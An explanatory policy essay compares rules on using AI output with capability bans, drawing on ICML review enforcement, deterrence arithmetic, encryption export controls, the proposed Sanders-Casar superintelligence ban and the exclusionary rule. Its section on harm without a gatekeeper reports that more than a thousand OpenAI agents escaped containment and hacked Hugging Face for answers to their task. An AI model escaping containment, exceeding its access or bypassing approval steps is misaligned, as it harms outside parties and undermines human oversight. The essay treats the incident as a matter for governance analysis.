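# Restricting how AI outputs may be used: the record of exclusion, reliance limits and disclosure, compared with capability bans

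## Four kinds of rule on the use of AI output

Governments and private institutions can limit the effects of artificial intelligence by restricting either the technology or the use of its output. A capability ban prohibits building, distributing or possessing a system that can do a given thing. An output-use rule leaves the system legal and restricts what people may do with the text, images, scores or identifications it produces. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a primer for American lawmakers, mentions a proposed capability ban, a Tennessee bill that would make it a felony to train a language model to provide emotional support. A scientific conference that forbids referees to write their reports with a language model has adopted an output-use rule, since referees may still own the model and use it for other work.

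In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) treat the choice between regulating models and regulating uses as central to policy on the most advanced AI. The effect of that choice is easiest to see by following a model from its development to the harm it causes.

### From the model to its effect

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides that path into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its example is spear phishing, which is fraud using messages tailored to one victim. A developer trains a general-purpose model and makes it available. A criminal uses it to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. An employee falls for one, the criminal gets into the company's files, and a foreign state buys their contents.

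A capability ban acts on development and diffusion. Developers' own milder measures, such as account checks and filters that block certain requests, also act there because they determine what a user can get out of the system. Output-use rules act later, when somebody wants to use the result. Often the output must pass through a gatekeeper to have its effect, such as a court that considers a machine-written brief or an employer that acts on a hiring score. Most output-use rules are instructions to gatekeepers or to the people who submit material to them.

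The argument for waiting until this late point is that rules can be more precise. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, worry that restrictions on capabilities may cut beneficial use more than misuse. They report that the image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat. A filter at that stage can assess only the request, while a later rule can take account of context. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that whether a synthetic video is satire or deception depends on how it circulates and how people receive it. Capability bans also get harder to enforce as building becomes cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million, and a company's claim two years later to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

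The argument against waiting until someone uses an AI output is that some harms happen without a gatekeeper to stop them. A phishing email goes straight to its victim, and its author may live abroad under a false name. Material such as sexual images of children is harmful in any context, so there is no reason to wait for someone to use it. Anderljung and Hazell would accept restrictions on capabilities where the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and a targeted restriction exists. Even then, they look for another control at a later stage. A model's design for a new toxin is dangerous only if someone can also get the ingredients, and governments already control many of those.

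### Exclusion, admissibility, reliance and disclosure

Output-use rules come in four kinds, and the names matter because people often use them loosely.

An exclusionary rule denies legal effect to information because of how somebody obtained or produced it. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition of use as evidence of intercepted wire or oral communications* (2020) is a clear example. It bars courts, agencies and legislative committees from receiving the contents of an illegally intercepted call, or any evidence derived from it. The bar applies even if the recording is accurate, just as American courts exclude what the police found in an unlawful search even if that evidence is reliable.

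An admissibility standard is a test that information must pass before a court or other body may consider it. The draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, whose text appears in the UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would let a party offer certain machine-generated evidence without an expert witness only if it met the reliability requirements for expert testimony. The draft is not in force. The federal judiciary's Standing Committee on rules sent it back for revision and further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

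A reliance prohibition forbids basing a decision solely on a machine's output, or on that output at all. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the strict version in 2026 as its Policy A, which barred referees from using a language model. A looser Policy B let them use one to understand a paper and to polish their wording. Many prohibitions on relying solely on a machine's output require human review, meaning a person must examine the output before it takes effect.

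Finally, a disclosure duty requires someone to say that they used AI or that AI made the content. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, sorted the January 2025 policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that 3,556 required authors to declare their use of AI, while only 27 banned it outright. On its own, a disclosure duty excludes no content and leaves readers to decide how much to discount it. Disclosure also helps people apply the other three kinds of rule, since a judge cannot apply a special test to AI output without knowing that AI produced it.

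Institutions mix these kinds of rule. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, announced that it would reject without review any paper that made extensive use of a language model without disclosing it. This rule requires disclosure and uses exclusion as the penalty.

### "Made by AI" and "not verified"

Rules of all four kinds can also be classified by what triggers them. An origin rule applies because AI produced the material, while a quality rule applies because the material is false, unreliable or unchecked, whoever or whatever produced it.

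ICLR has an origin rule that requires authors and referees to disclose their use of a language model. It also forbids them to make false claims or fabricate data, whether or not they used a model. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* likewise combines the two kinds of rule, and referees are responsible for the full content of their reviews under both of its policies. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a similar rule for lawyers, who must verify citations whether they come from Westlaw, the standard legal database, or from a chatbot.

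In practice, origin rules and quality rules differ in what an enforcer has to prove. Enforcing an origin rule requires establishing provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and what has happened to it since. Watermarks and detection software can sometimes establish this, but they leave large gaps. A quality rule can be enforced even when the source of a document is unknowable. For example, a clerk can catch an invented citation by looking up the case and failing to find it.

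Quality rules are not clearly better than origin rules. Checking quality can take as much effort as doing the work, and a conference that could easily tell good reviews from bad ones would have less need for rules about how referees write them. Some origin rules also protect interests unrelated to quality. Part of the dispute at ICML concerned authors' consent to having their papers fed to a model, and a good machine-written review does not meet the objection of an author who refused.

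A second weakness of origin rules is that AI use is a matter of degree. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that researchers saw a stronger need for disclosure when AI had helped with research design and analysis than when it had helped with writing, and less need the more a human had been involved. The disclosure statements in papers at two computer science conferences did not match those expectations. A one-line duty to disclose AI use puts the same obligation on an author who asked a model to fix the grammar and one who asked it to choose the statistical test.

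### Voiding and punishing

A gatekeeper that finds a forbidden use can respond in two ways. Voiding removes the benefit of the use, for example by excluding the evidence or disregarding the review. Punishing imposes a further loss on the person responsible.

ICML used both voiding and punishment in 2026, and its record is unusually complete. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 referees who had agreed to Policy A nonetheless used a language model, in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total. The organisers voided those reviews by deleting them. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of all submissions, because the referee whom each paper's authors had put forward in return for having it considered had broken the rule. This was punishment, since the rejections had nothing to do with the papers' content. The organisers deleted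 every review by the 51 referees who had broken the rule in more than half of their reviews, and removed those referees from the pool. Policy A was an origin rule and the chairs enforced it as one, stating that they were not judging the quality of the reviews.

Voiding can work even when the culprit is unknown. A court can refuse a forged document without deciding who forged it, while a fine requires an identified offender. But voiding requires a gatekeeper who can refuse the material, and it can't undo the effect of a faked photograph on people who have already seen it. It also burdens people who weren't at fault. At ICML, the organisers handling the affected papers had to look for replacement referees on short notice.

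Bernardi and colleagues borrow the terms "deterrence by denial" and "deterrence by punishment" from military strategy, and these roughly fit here. They add that although a penalty comes after the harm, the threat of it deters people beforehand, when they are deciding whether to go ahead. The size of the threatened penalty therefore matters.

### When a rule deters

A rule deters a calculating person when

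p × L > G

where p is the chance that somebody notices the forbidden use and sanctions it, L is the loss the user then suffers, and G is the gain from the use. The reasoning goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economist's analysis of law enforcement. In the version that Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, restates, an offender who gains Y and risks a fine f has the expected utility

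pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

If the offender values each dollar equally, this comes to Y − pf, which is negative exactly when pf exceeds Y. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction has an expected cost of $100 to the person considering the offence.

In an invented example, a consultant can save $1,200 of working time by handing in a machine-written report where the contract forbids it, and the sanction is $5,000. The rule deters only if the chance of detection is above 24 per cent (1,200 divided by 5,000). At 30 per cent the expected sanction is $1,500, more than the saving. At 10 per cent it is $500, and the consultant comes out $700 ahead on average.

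Those figures assume that a consultant who is caught keeps the $1,200. If the client also voids the report and refuses to pay for it, and the gain disappears too, the loss is $6,200 and the threshold falls to a little over 19 per cent. Voiding alone deters much less, because the consultant then risks only the $1,200, and p × 1,200 can never exceed 1,200. Somebody with nothing else at stake might as well try. Voiding still protects the client whenever the client catches the violation, and for many gatekeepers that is the main purpose, but it works as a deterrent only with a penalty as well, or at least when the attempt takes some money or effort.

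When detection is rare, a penalty has to be very large to deter. With the same $1,200 gain and a detection chance of half a per cent, it would have to exceed $240,000. Stigler gives two objections to such penalties. Extreme penalties for small offences leave no harsher ones for large offences, so a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take five thousand. Any real system also convicts some innocent people, whose losses grow with the penalty. That risk is serious when the charge is only that a text reads like a machine's. Curl and Rozenshtein, drawing on research into criminal deterrence, add that certainty of punishment matters far more than severity, and they would rather fund detection than raise statutory fines.

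A weak rule doesn't deter repeat offenders either, at least on this arithmetic. Stigler notes that the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of conviction for each offence. If the consultant's chance of discovery is 2 per cent per report, the chance of being caught at least once over fifty reports is 64 per cent. But those reports also bring in $60,000, against expected sanctions of $5,000.

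### Who notices

Everything then depends on p, which depends on particular people having a reason to look. In a lawsuit, the opponent reads the other side's filings hoping to find something wrong. Elsewhere, the person looking may be an auditor, a regulator with a budget, or someone the output harmed. Stigler observed that the state leaves much of this work to private citizens, who guard their own property and have to spot shoplifters themselves. Victims of a forbidden AI use are often in a worse position to detect it than shopkeepers are to detect theft. A job applicant screened out by a program sees only a rejection letter. Curl and Rozenshtein write that when nobody can observe compliance from outside, enforcement relies on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and catch fewer violations.

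When forbidden use is common, p falls further. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman 2005), a study of crime control for the US Department of Justice, describes how offences can overwhelm a fixed enforcement capacity, making each offender less likely to be punished. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a regulator can pursue 100 cases a year, picked at random, and proves every one. With 200 forbidden uses a year, p is 50 per cent. With 2,000 it is 5 per cent. For the consultant's $1,200 and $5,000, cheating becomes profitable above around 417 uses, so under the same rule and budget it can stay rare if it starts below that number or keep growing if it starts above. Kleiman's remedy is to concentrate enforcement on one offence or place at a time and to tell potential offenders so, which lowers the rate there and frees resources for the next target.

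That remedy assumes that an investigator will recognise the offence. With AI text this often fails, because a person can edit and retype it until no trace is left. Once most honest authors use a model to tidy their sentences, a telltale phrase also no longer identifies an offender. Agarwal and colleagues concede that their check at ICML was easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless referees, so the 1 per cent is a minimum.

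In journals, p can be very low. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI to help with the writing, about 0.1 per cent. The rate reached 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, and they estimate that for every paper that disclosed, about 40 showed statistical signs of AI use. Use grew just as fast in journals with AI policies as in journals without them, though some of the policies were too new to have had much effect. The method estimates AI use across groups of papers, so it cannot establish that any single paper used AI. It also cannot distinguish light polishing, which most policies permit, from wholesale generation. Even so, at 40 to 1, the gap would remain large if the estimate were well off. He and Bu suspect that some authors are unsure what counts and others fear that disclosure would bring harsher review. For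 the second group, G is the benefit of avoiding suspicion, and because hardly anyone checks, even a small G is enough to keep them from disclosing.

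## Bans on the technology itself: encryption exports and the proposed superintelligence ban

If a capability ban succeeds, gatekeepers do not have to recognise forbidden output, because no system exists to produce it. But somebody still has to detect people building or distributing the system. The United States found this hard to do with software in the 1990s, when it tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the country.

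### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit of key length doubles the number to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many for any computer to search.

Until 1996 the State Department kept most encryption software on the United States Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, and exporting it required a licence. Americans could still write, sell and use any cipher at home. This was a limited capability ban that applied only to exports, and its purpose was to keep foreign messages readable to American intelligence. The government readily licensed mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

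In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, and gave it away. An acquaintance posted it on online discussion boards, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. It was never clear whether posting a file on an American server counted as exporting it, or who the exporter was if thousands of strangers had made the copies.

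The rule also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* could be exported freely, but that a disk containing the book's source code could not. PGP's supporters took advantage of this difference. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

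Foreign programmers didn't need American code. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The encryption that American firms could export was also becoming easier to break. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using idle university computers, and in 1997 a Berkeley graduate student did it in three and a half hours. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

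The government relaxed its export controls in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one, and the department allowed exports of 56-bit encryption by companies that promised to develop products that let the authorities recover keys. It largely dropped that condition in 1998. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review, and anyone could publish source code after notifying the government.

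The export controls on encryption worked on large firms such as Netscape and Microsoft, which the government could easily find and which had a lot to lose. For most of the 1990s, foreign buyers of American browsers and office software got only 40-bit keys. The controls failed to stop the spread of a free program that anyone could copy. They also weakened security in the United States, where many people ended up with the 40-bit version because it was easier to distribute. In 2015, security researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

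### Code as speech

The encryption rules also faced a First Amendment challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued with the EFF's help. The trial judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing, which American courts rarely accept.

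In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. Officials could also refuse a licence at their discretion, with no firm deadline or court review.

That decision is a weaker precedent than people often suppose, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the case went back to the trial court. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it also sent the case back without striking the rules down. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that programs are speech but upheld an order against posting software that unlocked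 DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

The speech argument is probably weaker for AI. People write source code partly for other people to read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that a training run produces, and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading them. A law against publishing weights would still face a challenge on speech grounds. A law against training a model has less to do with publication, and *Corley* suggests that courts would take into account what the system can do.

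### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The broadest capability ban now before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September.

The bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives two alternative tests. A system is superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test was wider when the sponsors announced the bill. A summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The change matters because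 a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks will presumably arrive before one that beats them at most tasks.

A second prohibition covers less advanced systems. It applies to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such traits and that having any one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside the company that made it. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research and development or greatly accelerate it, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological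 weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

The bill would also impose an immediate pause on advanced AI systems, which its section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. According to Stan, the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. A president who disliked AI regulation and left the department short of staff would therefore prolong the pause.

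The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said individuals who violated the ban would face up to 20 years in prison and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", and compared this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would monitor leading systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, which matters because a developer may not know what a system can do until it has trained and tested it.

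Training the biggest models, like making weapons-grade uranium, takes large facilities that inspectors can look for. But a finished model is a set of files. If someone steals or publishes them, the authorities face the same problem they faced with PGP, although running a very large model still requires expensive hardware.

The bill's sponsors point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each committed in some form to halt or delay work if their safeguards failed to keep up with their systems, and argue that none has taken meaningful steps to honour that commitment. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a Google DeepMind software engineer, speaking in a personal capacity, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

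Some critics share the concern behind the bill but object to its remedy. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, accepts in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency. But he opposes a permanent ban adopted by the United States alone. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. Casar has acknowledged objections to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls, which would face the same difficulty as the encryption controls of the 1990s, when other countries had their own programmers.

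Reason, a libertarian magazine, raises a different objection to the precursor traits, arguing that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The objection is a good one, because the sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. Whether a doubling is a "great" acceleration is debatable, but "automate" has no such qualifier. Supporters could answer that the bill is meant to stop today's systems. In that case the permanent ban on precursors does more than the temporary pause, and voters should be told so.

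Encryption officials had a much easier line to apply, because anybody could count the bits in a key. There is no such measure for "could lead to", or for the ability to deceive. Inspectors would have to test for these traits, and a test that finds nothing may mean only that the testers didn't find the right prompt. By the reasoning in the previous section, a 20-year sentence deters very little if the authorities can rarely prove an offence, though it probably does deter a few large companies whose systems many outsiders will examine.

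The bill has not become law. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress sitting in September, and if it hasn't passed when a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Casar has proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress, and thinks it might win some Republican votes. The September bill would be little help in drafting it, because it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and, as Reason notes, never defines it.

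### Regulating uses, models or developers

Opponents of capability bans usually propose rules on use instead. Matt Perault, who heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should enforce laws against fraud, discrimination and other harms when someone breaks them with AI, and leave model development alone. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in this answer because it invests in AI companies, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A small company can't afford the lawyers and paperwork that model rules require, while a law against fraud costs an honest firm little. "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, also favors rules on use. The history of encryption export controls gives this view some support, because a rule on use can still be enforced after the software leaks.

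Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation, objects that rules on use cover far more activity than rules on models. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but hospitals, banks, landlords, schools and employers all use them, and a use law can require each of these to assess its risks, keep records and notify people. A proposal that places little burden on AI developers may therefore place a large one on the economy. An advocate of use rules can reply that many of these institutions already answer to regulators, and that a narrow rule, such as a court's requirement to check citations, adds almost nothing to what they should already be doing. Ball's objection is strongest against broad statutes that cover every "high-risk" decision in every industry.

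Governments that regulate models usually choose which ones to cover by the amount of computing used in training. Developers know this figure before training begins, but they can test a model for dangerous capabilities only after some training. Computing is a rough guide to capability, and a high threshold exempts nearly all developers because few organisations can pay for such large training runs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

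Critics such as Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, answer that the link between computing and risk is loose and keeps changing. Developers can improve a model after training or let it compute for longer on each question, and the training total may not count either. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today with 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two years, after three halvings. That is an eighth of the threshold, so the pause in the Sanders bill would not cover it.

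The threshold also catches more models as budgets grow. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ by the middle of 2025. A fixed number can therefore become both too strict for ordinary models and too lax for efficient ones. An agency could revise the threshold, as the American government revised its limits on encryption key length, but each of those revisions came years after the technology had advanced.

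Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than particular uses or models. A law could identify these companies by how much they spend on AI research and development each year. Bank supervision similarly covers an institution and its practices without requiring a separate licence for each loan. This approach suits risks that don't belong to any one model, such as poor security around weights, or powerful systems that a company uses internally and never releases. It would also spare start-ups, and a developer couldn't escape the rules by training a model just under a computing limit. However, a smaller or foreign firm might produce something dangerous on a modest budget, and a spending threshold would exempt it. The proposal also depends on the important developers being few, large and easy to find, which is the condition that made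 the encryption licences work on Netscape.

### Harm without a gatekeeper

Apart from the question of who bears the burden, Perault's position is limited because output-use rules have little effect without a gatekeeper that can decline to rely on the output.

Much possible misuse involves output that only the user sees and relies on, as when someone uses a model to help make a weapon. Criminal law still applies, but it depends on deterrence, and the threat of prison means little to someone who expects to die in the attack or can't be identified afterwards. The penalty is also limited to the money and years a person has to lose, while the damage may be thousands of times greater. Bans on nudification tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, respond to the same gap, because the image can humiliate its subject before any platform can refuse it.

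AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, widen the gap. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of answers to their assignment. Hugging Face never received an output that it could accept or decline. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to the Act's sponsors, so no human reviewer stepped in either.

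Laws against hacking cover a break-in, but they require a person who intended it. If no one did, the remaining responsibility lies with the company that built or ran the agents, for failing to contain them. That is a rule about developers, of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, and it applies whether or not a capability ban would have prohibited the system.

An operator can create a gatekeeper where none exists by requiring an agent to get a person's approval before it spends money or changes anything outside its own workspace. This works for a handful of decisions a day, but an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour would either wait constantly for its reviewer or have a reviewer who approves everything. The approval step also protects outsiders only as long as the agent can't bypass it. Checks at the receiving end don't depend on the agent's operator. A bank that delays an unusual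 transfer until it has phoned the customer can stop the payment without knowing whether a person or a program ordered it.

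## Illegally obtained evidence: the American exclusionary rule

Since 1914, American judges have refused evidence because of how the police got it. Under this exclusionary rule, the court stops prosecutors from using what an illegal search produced, but the officer who made the search usually goes unpunished.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures but does not specify what should happen to evidence police obtain this way. For most of the nineteenth century, courts admitted it and left the victim of the search to sue for trespass.

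### From Weeks to Mapp

Police and a federal marshal searched Fremont Weeks's home in Kansas City without a warrant, and prosecutors used papers from the search to convict him of sending lottery tickets through the post. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court held unanimously that federal courts could not use papers that federal officers had seized in this way. The decision did not bind state police, and until 1960 they could hand the results of an illegal search to federal prosecutors, a practice lawyers called the silver platter.

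In May 1957, according to Justice Clark in *Mapp v. Ohio*, three Cleveland officers went to Dollree Mapp's house after a tip that somebody was hiding there. She refused to let them in without a warrant. They came back with more officers, forced a door and waved a paper they said was a warrant, though nobody produced one at her trial. They found some obscene books and pictures, and Ohio convicted her of possessing them. In 1961 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and extended the exclusionary rule to state courts, which process about 90 per cent of American criminal cases.

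The Court has given two reasons for the rule. One is that a judge who uses illegally seized evidence takes part in the illegality. The other is that exclusion deters the police from violating the Constitution "by removing the incentive to disregard it", in words Clark quoted from an earlier decision. Oaks (1970), in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, observed that deterrence was the reason that decided cases. In 1965, for example, the Court refused to reopen older convictions under *Mapp* because freeing those prisoners could not change searches that had already happened. Basing the rule on deterrence lets a court drop it wherever the court thinks exclusion would not deter anybody.

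### Tracing evidence back to the search

A rule that excluded only the seized object would be easy to evade. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), federal officers had illegally taken a company's papers, photographed them, returned the originals on a judge's order, and then demanded the same papers by subpoena. The Court refused to allow the subpoena. Courts now call evidence derived from an illegal search the "fruit of the poisonous tree", a phrase from a 1939 wiretap case.

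However, courts do not exclude everything that an illegal search leads to. Under *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), they ask whether police got the evidence by exploiting the illegality or by sufficiently separate means.

Officers break into a man's garage without a warrant and find a ledger. It lists the address of a storage unit and the name of a buyer. Prosecutors cannot use the ledger to prove the man's guilt. The officers then put the address in a warrant application, search the unit and find forty stolen laptops. The warrant does not save the laptops, because the police could not have applied for it without the ledger. The result changes if one fact in the story changes:

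- A detective who knows nothing of the garage has already got the address from an informant, and her warrant application relies only on that. The laptops come in because they have an **independent source**. In *Murray v. United States* (1988) the Court applied this even to agents who had illegally looked inside a warehouse before getting their warrant, as long as what they saw neither prompted the application nor appeared in it.
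- The man is behind on his rent, and the storage company is due to open the unit on Friday and report any stolen goods, as it always does. The laptops come in through **inevitable discovery**. The leading case, *Nix v. Williams* (1984), concerned a murdered child whose body lay in the path of about 200 volunteers who were already searching. Prosecutors must show that the lawful discovery was more likely than not.
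- The buyer hears about the arrest and walks into the police station three weeks later to make a statement. The link to the garage is probably too weak to matter, which lawyers call **attenuation**. Judges consider how much time passed, what happened in between and how flagrant the police misconduct was.

Attenuation can happen within minutes. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer stopped a man illegally, learned he had an outstanding warrant for a traffic offence, arrested him and found drugs. The Court admitted the drugs because the discovery of the warrant came between the stop and the search.

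Prosecutors can still use even the ledger in some cases. If they charge the buyer, he cannot have it excluded, because the police searched someone else's garage. If the garage's owner testifies that he never kept a ledger, prosecutors may show it to the jury to contradict him.

### Good faith

The good-faith exception, which comes from the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Leon* (1984), depends on the officer's conduct and not on the chain of evidence. Police in Burbank, California, had investigated suspected drug dealers on the word of an informant with no track record. An experienced officer prepared a warrant application, several prosecutors reviewed it, and a judge signed the warrant. Police found large quantities of drugs in the searches. A federal judge later ruled that the application had not shown probable cause, the level of suspicion a warrant requires, and excluded much of the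 evidence.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It reasoned that the officer had done everything the law required, so excluding the drugs would penalise him for a judge's mistake and deter nobody. The exception does not protect an officer who lies in the application, or one who relies on a warrant so poorly supported that no reasonable officer would trust it. States may be stricter under their own constitutions, and Dripps mentions in *Living With Leon* that Mississippi's highest court rejected the exception.

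*Herring v. United States* (2009) took the idea further. Alabama officers arrested a man because a neighbouring county's computer listed a warrant that the county had withdrawn five months earlier, and they found drugs and a pistol on him. By five votes to four, the Court admitted both because the record-keeping error was careless rather than deliberate. The Congressional Research Service's *Davis v. United States* reads the 2011 decision in that case as strengthening the impression that only police culpability now counts. Courts will usually admit evidence found by an officer who reasonably trusted a wrong computer record, so the rule gives police departments only a weak reason to correct their databases.

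### The wiretap statute

In 1968 Congress wrote a separate exclusionary rule for wiretaps, section 2515 of the federal criminal code. Unlike the Fourth Amendment rule, it covers private wiretappers, so a husband who bugs his wife's phone cannot use the recording in their divorce. It also applies to grand juries, the panels that decide whether to bring charges. In 1972 the Supreme Court allowed grand jury witnesses to refuse questions based on illegal wiretaps, but in 1974 it denied them that protection when the questions were based on an illegal search.

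Courts have less freedom to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a statute than those of a rule judges created. Federal appeals courts have nevertheless disagreed about whether the good-faith exception applies to wiretaps. Congress also did not add email to section 2515 when it made intercepting email illegal in 1986.

### What the studies measured

Ohio admitted illegally seized evidence until *Mapp*, and the Cincinnati police kept unusually detailed records, so Oaks compared the city's figures before and after the decision. Drug and weapons cases depend on physical evidence, so arrests for them should have fallen if officers had relied on illegal searches and then stopped, but arrests did not fall. The police also seized about as many guns, knives and drugs in the eighteen months after the decision as in the eighteen months before. Gambling convictions dropped from an average of 771 a year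 to 308, but the police had started cutting back gambling raids in 1959, two years before *Mapp*.

This is weak evidence against deterrence, because nobody counted the illegal searches. Officers who had learned to get warrants might have made just as many arrests. Oaks concluded that the data neither proved nor disproved a deterrent effect.

The Chicago figures are harder to dismiss, because illegal searches were clearly still routine in gambling, drug and concealed-weapons cases decades after Illinois began excluding illegally seized evidence in 1923. On twelve sample days in 1969, Chicago courts released 45 per cent of gambling defendants, 33 per cent of drug defendants and 24 per cent of people charged with carrying concealed weapons after judges excluded the evidence. Judges in Washington, D.C., granted far fewer motions to exclude, but prosecutors there screened cases before court, so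 judges would never have seen many of the illegal searches.

In New York the rule seems to have changed what officers said. Columbia law students compared police reports of misdemeanour drug arrests in the six months from September 1960 with those from the same months a year later. The share in which uniformed officers said the drugs had been hidden on the suspect fell from 31 to 9 per cent. The share in which suspects had supposedly dropped the drugs or held them in plain sight rose from 28 to 40 per cent. Prosecutors and judges the students interviewed thought officers were inventing these stories. Some police told Oaks that officers had instead begun rushing at suspects to make them panic and throw the drugs away.

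Later researchers counted the cases that prosecutors lost because of the rule. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 2,804 cases that 38 federal prosecutors' offices handled in July and August 1978. NCJRS's *Impact of the Exclusionary Rule on Federal Criminal Prosecutions* (1979), a summary from the Justice Department's research library, reports that 11 per cent of charged defendants asked a judge to exclude evidence under the Fourth Amendment. Judges refused the overwhelming majority of these requests. Of the defendants whom prosecutors declined to charge, 0.4 per cent were not charged because of search problems.

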